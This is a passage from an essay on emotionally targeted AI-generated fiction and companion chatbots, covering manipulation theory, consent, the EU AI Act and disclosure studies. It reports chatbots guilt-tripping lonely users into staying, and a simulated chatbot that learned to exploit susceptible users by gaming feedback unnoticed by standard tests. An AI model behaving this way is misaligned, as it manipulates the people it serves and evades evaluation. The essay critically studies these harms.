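| Thriller tuned to its reader | No, if she asked for it | Only on the loose reading | No, the fear suits the story |
| Story with a concealed sponsor | Yes | Not clearly | Depends on what she ends up believing and fearing |
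| Companion that plays on loneliness | Partly | Not clearly | Usually |

In the first case, Ines asks a chatbot for a thriller and lets it use what it knows about her. It sets the climax in a flooded cellar because she once mentioned that she fears cellars. She may not realise why the scene is so effective, but she knows the story is meant to frighten her, and nobody is trying to influence a decision. According to Noggle's entry, playing on emotions in drama need not be wrong. The case changes if the company charges by the chapter and the chatbot learns to end each one where Ines, reading at midnight, is most likely to pay for the next.

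In the second case, Ines finds the story about the drawer of bills on a literary website that doesn't mention the insurer. This is hidden influence, because she can't easily discover who paid for the story or why. The case is harder to classify under the other definitions. She can think clearly about her finances after reading the story, and if she has no savings, some dread about her son's future may be justified. Her only mistake might then be about who is speaking to her. It would be a more serious mistake if the story led her to believe that her son would have to repay her loans himself in a country where he wouldn't.

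A companion chatbot that begs a lonely user not to leave is influencing her fairly openly. In De Freitas and colleagues' study of companion apps, people often responded to such appeals by politely repeating that they were leaving. They could see that the appeals were meant to keep them talking, though they may not have seen that the company earned money from longer conversations. Noggle's account better explains what is wrong with these appeals. Guilt about abandoning a chatbot is misplaced unless it has feelings to hurt, and someone who stays up talking while thinking she should be asleep is acting against her own judgment.

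No single definition handles all three cases well. The philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests that in applied ethics, identifying what people object to in an influence often matters more than agreeing on a definition. That seems right for tailored text. The sponsored story is objectionable because of what Ines doesn't know, so telling her would largely fix it. But the companion may make her feel guilty even when she knows everything, and that guilt is what makes it objectionable.

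Susser and his co-authors require intent, which makes their account hard to apply to software. An insurer that tests ten endings and keeps the one that sells most may have no idea why it works. Noggle's entry describes several responses, including denying that such systems manipulate and dropping the requirement of intent. Michael Klenk proposes instead that people manipulate when they don't care whether their method shows the other person any reasons. This fits the insurer well. Its managers didn't set out to exploit anybody's guilt, but they built a process that keeps whichever ending sells the most policies, whether the reasons it gives are good or bad.

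Manipulation can also be wrong when it does no harm. Even if Ines is better off with the policy, many philosophers would object that the insurer treated her as a device to operate instead of someone to reason with, or that it interfered with her ability to decide for herself.

### Why readers might want tailored stories

One interviewee in *To Prompt or Not to Prompt* (Jerrentrup and Villalba, 2026) imagined asking for a thriller set in a colonial period when women had a very different role in society, so that the plot would teach the history. Readers could also ask to have material removed, so someone who has lived through violence could request a crime story without it. A smoker might want stories that make him dread cigarettes, and a person rehearsing a difficult conversation might want a story in which the conversation goes badly but everyone gets through it.

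Jerrentrup and Villalba worry that people will mostly request what they already like, learn little from it and have fewer stories in common with others. People may also keep avoiding a painful subject and never deal with it. Jerrentrup and Villalba have little evidence about how often any of this happens. Of the 65 German students they surveyed in June 2025, about a third knew they could generate personalized fiction, and none had done so. The ChatGPT conversations that Gupta and Antoniak studied show that many other people already generate fiction, some heavily.

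The defence of tailored fiction has to rest on what the reader wants, since the fact that every story affects its readers doesn't justify any particular effect. A defender might argue that a writer may as well choose the effect if there will be one anyway. Noggle's entry has a good reply to the same argument about nudges, which are small changes in how someone presents a choice. Passengers on a crowded subway car can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes.

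### What consent to being moved covers

Someone who opens a horror novel agrees to be frightened without knowing on which page. The author can't ask permission for each shock without spoiling it, so the reader has to consent to a kind of feeling and a purpose. Ines can agree to let a thriller scare her for fun without agreeing to let an insurer scare her into buying something. Wanting a frightening story doesn't give a company permission to search a year of her messages for what frightens her. Facebook's researchers interpreted consent much more broadly in the emotional contagion experiment, treating acceptance of a data policy as informed consent.

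Consent to a story also depends on being able to stop. A reader can close a book at any time, but an AI companion that pleads with departing users interferes with their ability to withdraw consent. Asking an attached user for permission doesn't solve this. Most medical ethicists hold that manipulation can invalidate consent, and the same reasoning applies if manipulation created the attachment.

People can also consent to changes in themselves. The smoker wants to feel more dread than he does now, and he has chosen the method. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* gives another example, an AI system that uses subliminal techniques to help people learn a language. The Commission doesn't consider this manipulative if users are told what the system does and freely choose to use it.

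### The European ban

The European Union's AI Act contains two bans that bear on emotional targeting. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

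Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not proof that the system impaired an informed decision, on the assumption that people in these groups are already less able to protect themselves.

The Commission's guidelines on both bans, published in February 2025, are broader than the hidden-influence definition. Under the guidelines, a technique can be manipulative even if people notice it, as long as they can't resist it, and even if nobody intended the manipulation. The guidelines mention systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data or by gaming human feedback, much as the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' simulations learned to encourage its most susceptible users. A provider has a defence if the behaviour was incidental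 and the provider had taken suitable precautions.

Under the guidelines, authorities normally ask how a technique would affect an average member of the targeted group, but they may consider a specific individual when the manipulation is highly personalized. The Commission's examples of manipulative techniques include messages tailored from personal data, if they influence people to the point of significant harm. Another example, close to Harari's sensors, is a system that secretly reads shoppers' emotions and offers them higher prices when they are most likely to buy. Personalized advertising is not inherently manipulative, as Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes.

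The harm threshold excludes many cases because the effect on each individual must be significant, however many people are affected. Harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and authorities consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Suppose the insurer's best ending persuades 2,000 extra people out of a million to pay €20 a month for cover they don't need. Together they lose €480,000 a year, but each loses €240, which an authority might well consider too little.

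Ines would probably fall outside the second ban too. The guidelines mention systems that target unnecessary insurance at older people with reduced cognitive capacities, and under them being over-indebted can count as a specific economic situation. But Ines is the mother of a young child, the debts were her father's, and a fear that comes from family history isn't one of the listed vulnerabilities.

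Loneliness isn't on the list of vulnerabilities either, because the Commission says anyone may experience it. A companion app that exploits lonely people could still break the first ban, and the guidelines describe an app that makes users emotionally dependent and contributes to suicidal behaviour. But users may not have been especially vulnerable when they signed up. *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* describes emergent vulnerabilities, which develop through the conversations themselves and fit badly into a law built on stable categories. BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026) recommends that the Act clearly recognise dependency and emotional manipulation as psychological damage, without requiring physical harm. The guidelines and the Act's introductory recitals already mention psychological harm, but Article 5 itself refers only to significant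 harm.

Other European laws sometimes set a lower threshold for a violation. Under consumer law, an authority only has to show that an unfair practice is likely to change an average consumer's decision to buy. Data protection law requires companies to use personal data fairly, and the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing manipulative interfaces. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says that the relationship between these rules and the AI Act's bans still needs clarifying.

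The bans have applied since February 2025 and the fines since that August. Authorities can fine a company up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission wants them to interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high. Each member state had to name its authorities by August 2025, and anyone who suspects a violation can complain to them. An earlier post in the same series by the Future of Privacy Forum describes this arrangement as highly fragmented and decentralized. *AI Therapy under the EU AI Act*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that the guidelines bind the Commission in how it applies the law. However, national authorities will handle most cases.

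### American state laws and developers' own rules

American states have started by regulating companion chatbots. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companion apps to tell users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. The apps must also have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar rules on suicide. It also requires a company to notify users whenever a reasonable person might mistake its chatbot for a human, and to remind users it knows are minors every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. Legislators removed a provision from an earlier version of the bill that would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep chatting. Neither state's law directly forbids a chatbot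 to beg an adult to stay, and most people who answer such a plea presumably already know that it comes from a machine.

Model developers' own rules go further on paper. In its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI promised not to let anyone use them to undermine human autonomy or to carry out targeted or large-scale manipulation. But OpenAI also wants its models to be useful to the developers who build products with them. These aims can conflict in emotional targeting, because the developer may be working for an insurer, while the autonomy at stake belongs to Ines, who isn't part of the conversation.

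Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, comes close to Noggle's standard. It allows Claude to appeal to someone's emotions when the appeal is accurate and relevant, but not to exploit psychological weaknesses. This rule covers Claude's own attempts to influence people. When a customer asks for persuasive text, Claude has to weigh the likely harm instead.

Such rules work better for companion chatbots than for sponsored stories. A developer can train a chatbot not to make departing users feel guilty, then test whether the training worked. But a request for 800 words about a woman clearing out her father's kitchen looks harmless, and nothing in the request shows that an insurer will publish the story without naming itself as the sponsor. The insurer could also download a free model such as Qwen and run it without the developer's supervision.

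### What readers do when they learn that AI wrote a text

Disclosure is the most common remedy in these laws, and it changes what people think of an author. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) had 261 people in Japan read texts such as letters, news reports and passages from novels, and rate the supposed author of each. The researchers then told them that AI had written or edited a certain share of the text, from 0 to 100 percent, highlighted those sentences and asked for new ratings. GPT-4o had actually written all of the texts, and the researchers had picked the highlighted sentences at random.

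Ratings of the author's trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability fell further as AI's share of the text grew. On a seven-point scale, trustworthiness fell about a third of a point further for personal letters than for descriptive texts such as encyclopedia entries, and likability fell about half a point further. Trustworthiness fell no further for fiction than for descriptive texts. One reader doubted the sincerity of an apology after hearing that AI had contributed 10 percent of it. People who knew more about AI minded its use less.

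Readers may have thought they were supposed to change their ratings because they were asked for the same ones twice. But that can't easily explain why ratings fell more when the share was higher, since readers saw only one share for each text.

The ratings were about the author, though, and Ines could think less of whoever sent her the drawer story and still buy the policy. Experiments that measured persuasion more directly suggest that disclosure has much less effect on it. Disclosure made no significant difference to how well Matz and colleagues' personality-matched ads worked, and warnings didn't remove the advantage of the political ads that Carrella and colleagues tested. In Wei and colleagues' small experiment, revealing the hidden sensors didn't clearly change the chatbot's effect on opinions either. None of the three studies rules out some effect from disclosure.

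A label saying that a machine wrote a story about debt should have a weak effect, because that fact doesn't make debt less frightening or the story's claims less likely to be true. A label saying that an insurer paid for the story should help Ines more, because it gives her a reason to wonder what the story leaves out, though these experiments didn't compare the two.

### Limits on data, sponsors and goals

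European consumer law already forbids companies from passing off paid media promotion as editorial content, which covers something very like the concealed drawer story. A rule requiring companies to disclose sponsorship is easy to follow and leaves readers free to enjoy whatever they like, but it is harder to apply to conversation. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would put advertising on ChatGPT's free tier, and people use the same chatbot to talk about grief and money. A label can distinguish an advertisement from the chatbot's answer, but it doesn't help if the sponsor has also influenced the answer.

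Limits on personal data would probably reduce average persuasion only a little, since personal information added less than one point in Hackenburg and colleagues' British experiments. A stronger argument for such limits is that they might protect people like Ines, whose messages reveal a particular fear that a seller could use. The Digital Services Act stops online platforms from targeting advertisements with profiles based on sensitive data, such as health or religion, but that category doesn't include a family's debts. Data rules also do little about co-writing systems like the As-If Machine, because users supply the painful details themselves.

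Rules about what systems maximize would address manipulation that nobody planned. A regulator could forbid companies from rewarding a companion chatbot for the minutes users spend chatting after they say goodbye, or require an insurer to judge its stories by a better measure than sales. Suppose one story ending sells 1,200 policies and 300 buyers cancel within a month, while another sells 1,000 and 50 cancel. A system that maximizes sales would choose the first ending, but one that maximizes policies still in force after a month would choose the second, because it leaves 950 policies rather than 900.

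This is the most direct way to limit a feedback loop, and also the hardest to enforce. An inspector would need access to a company's training goals and test results, and average results wouldn't be enough. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, the harm fell on a small minority of users, and standard tests didn't detect it. The inspector would have to look separately at the users most likely to be susceptible, so somebody would have to identify them. Any replacement goal will also have flaws. For example, an insurer whose goal is to maximise the number of policies still in force after a month would still favour a story that sells people cover they don't need, as long as they don't cancel within the month.
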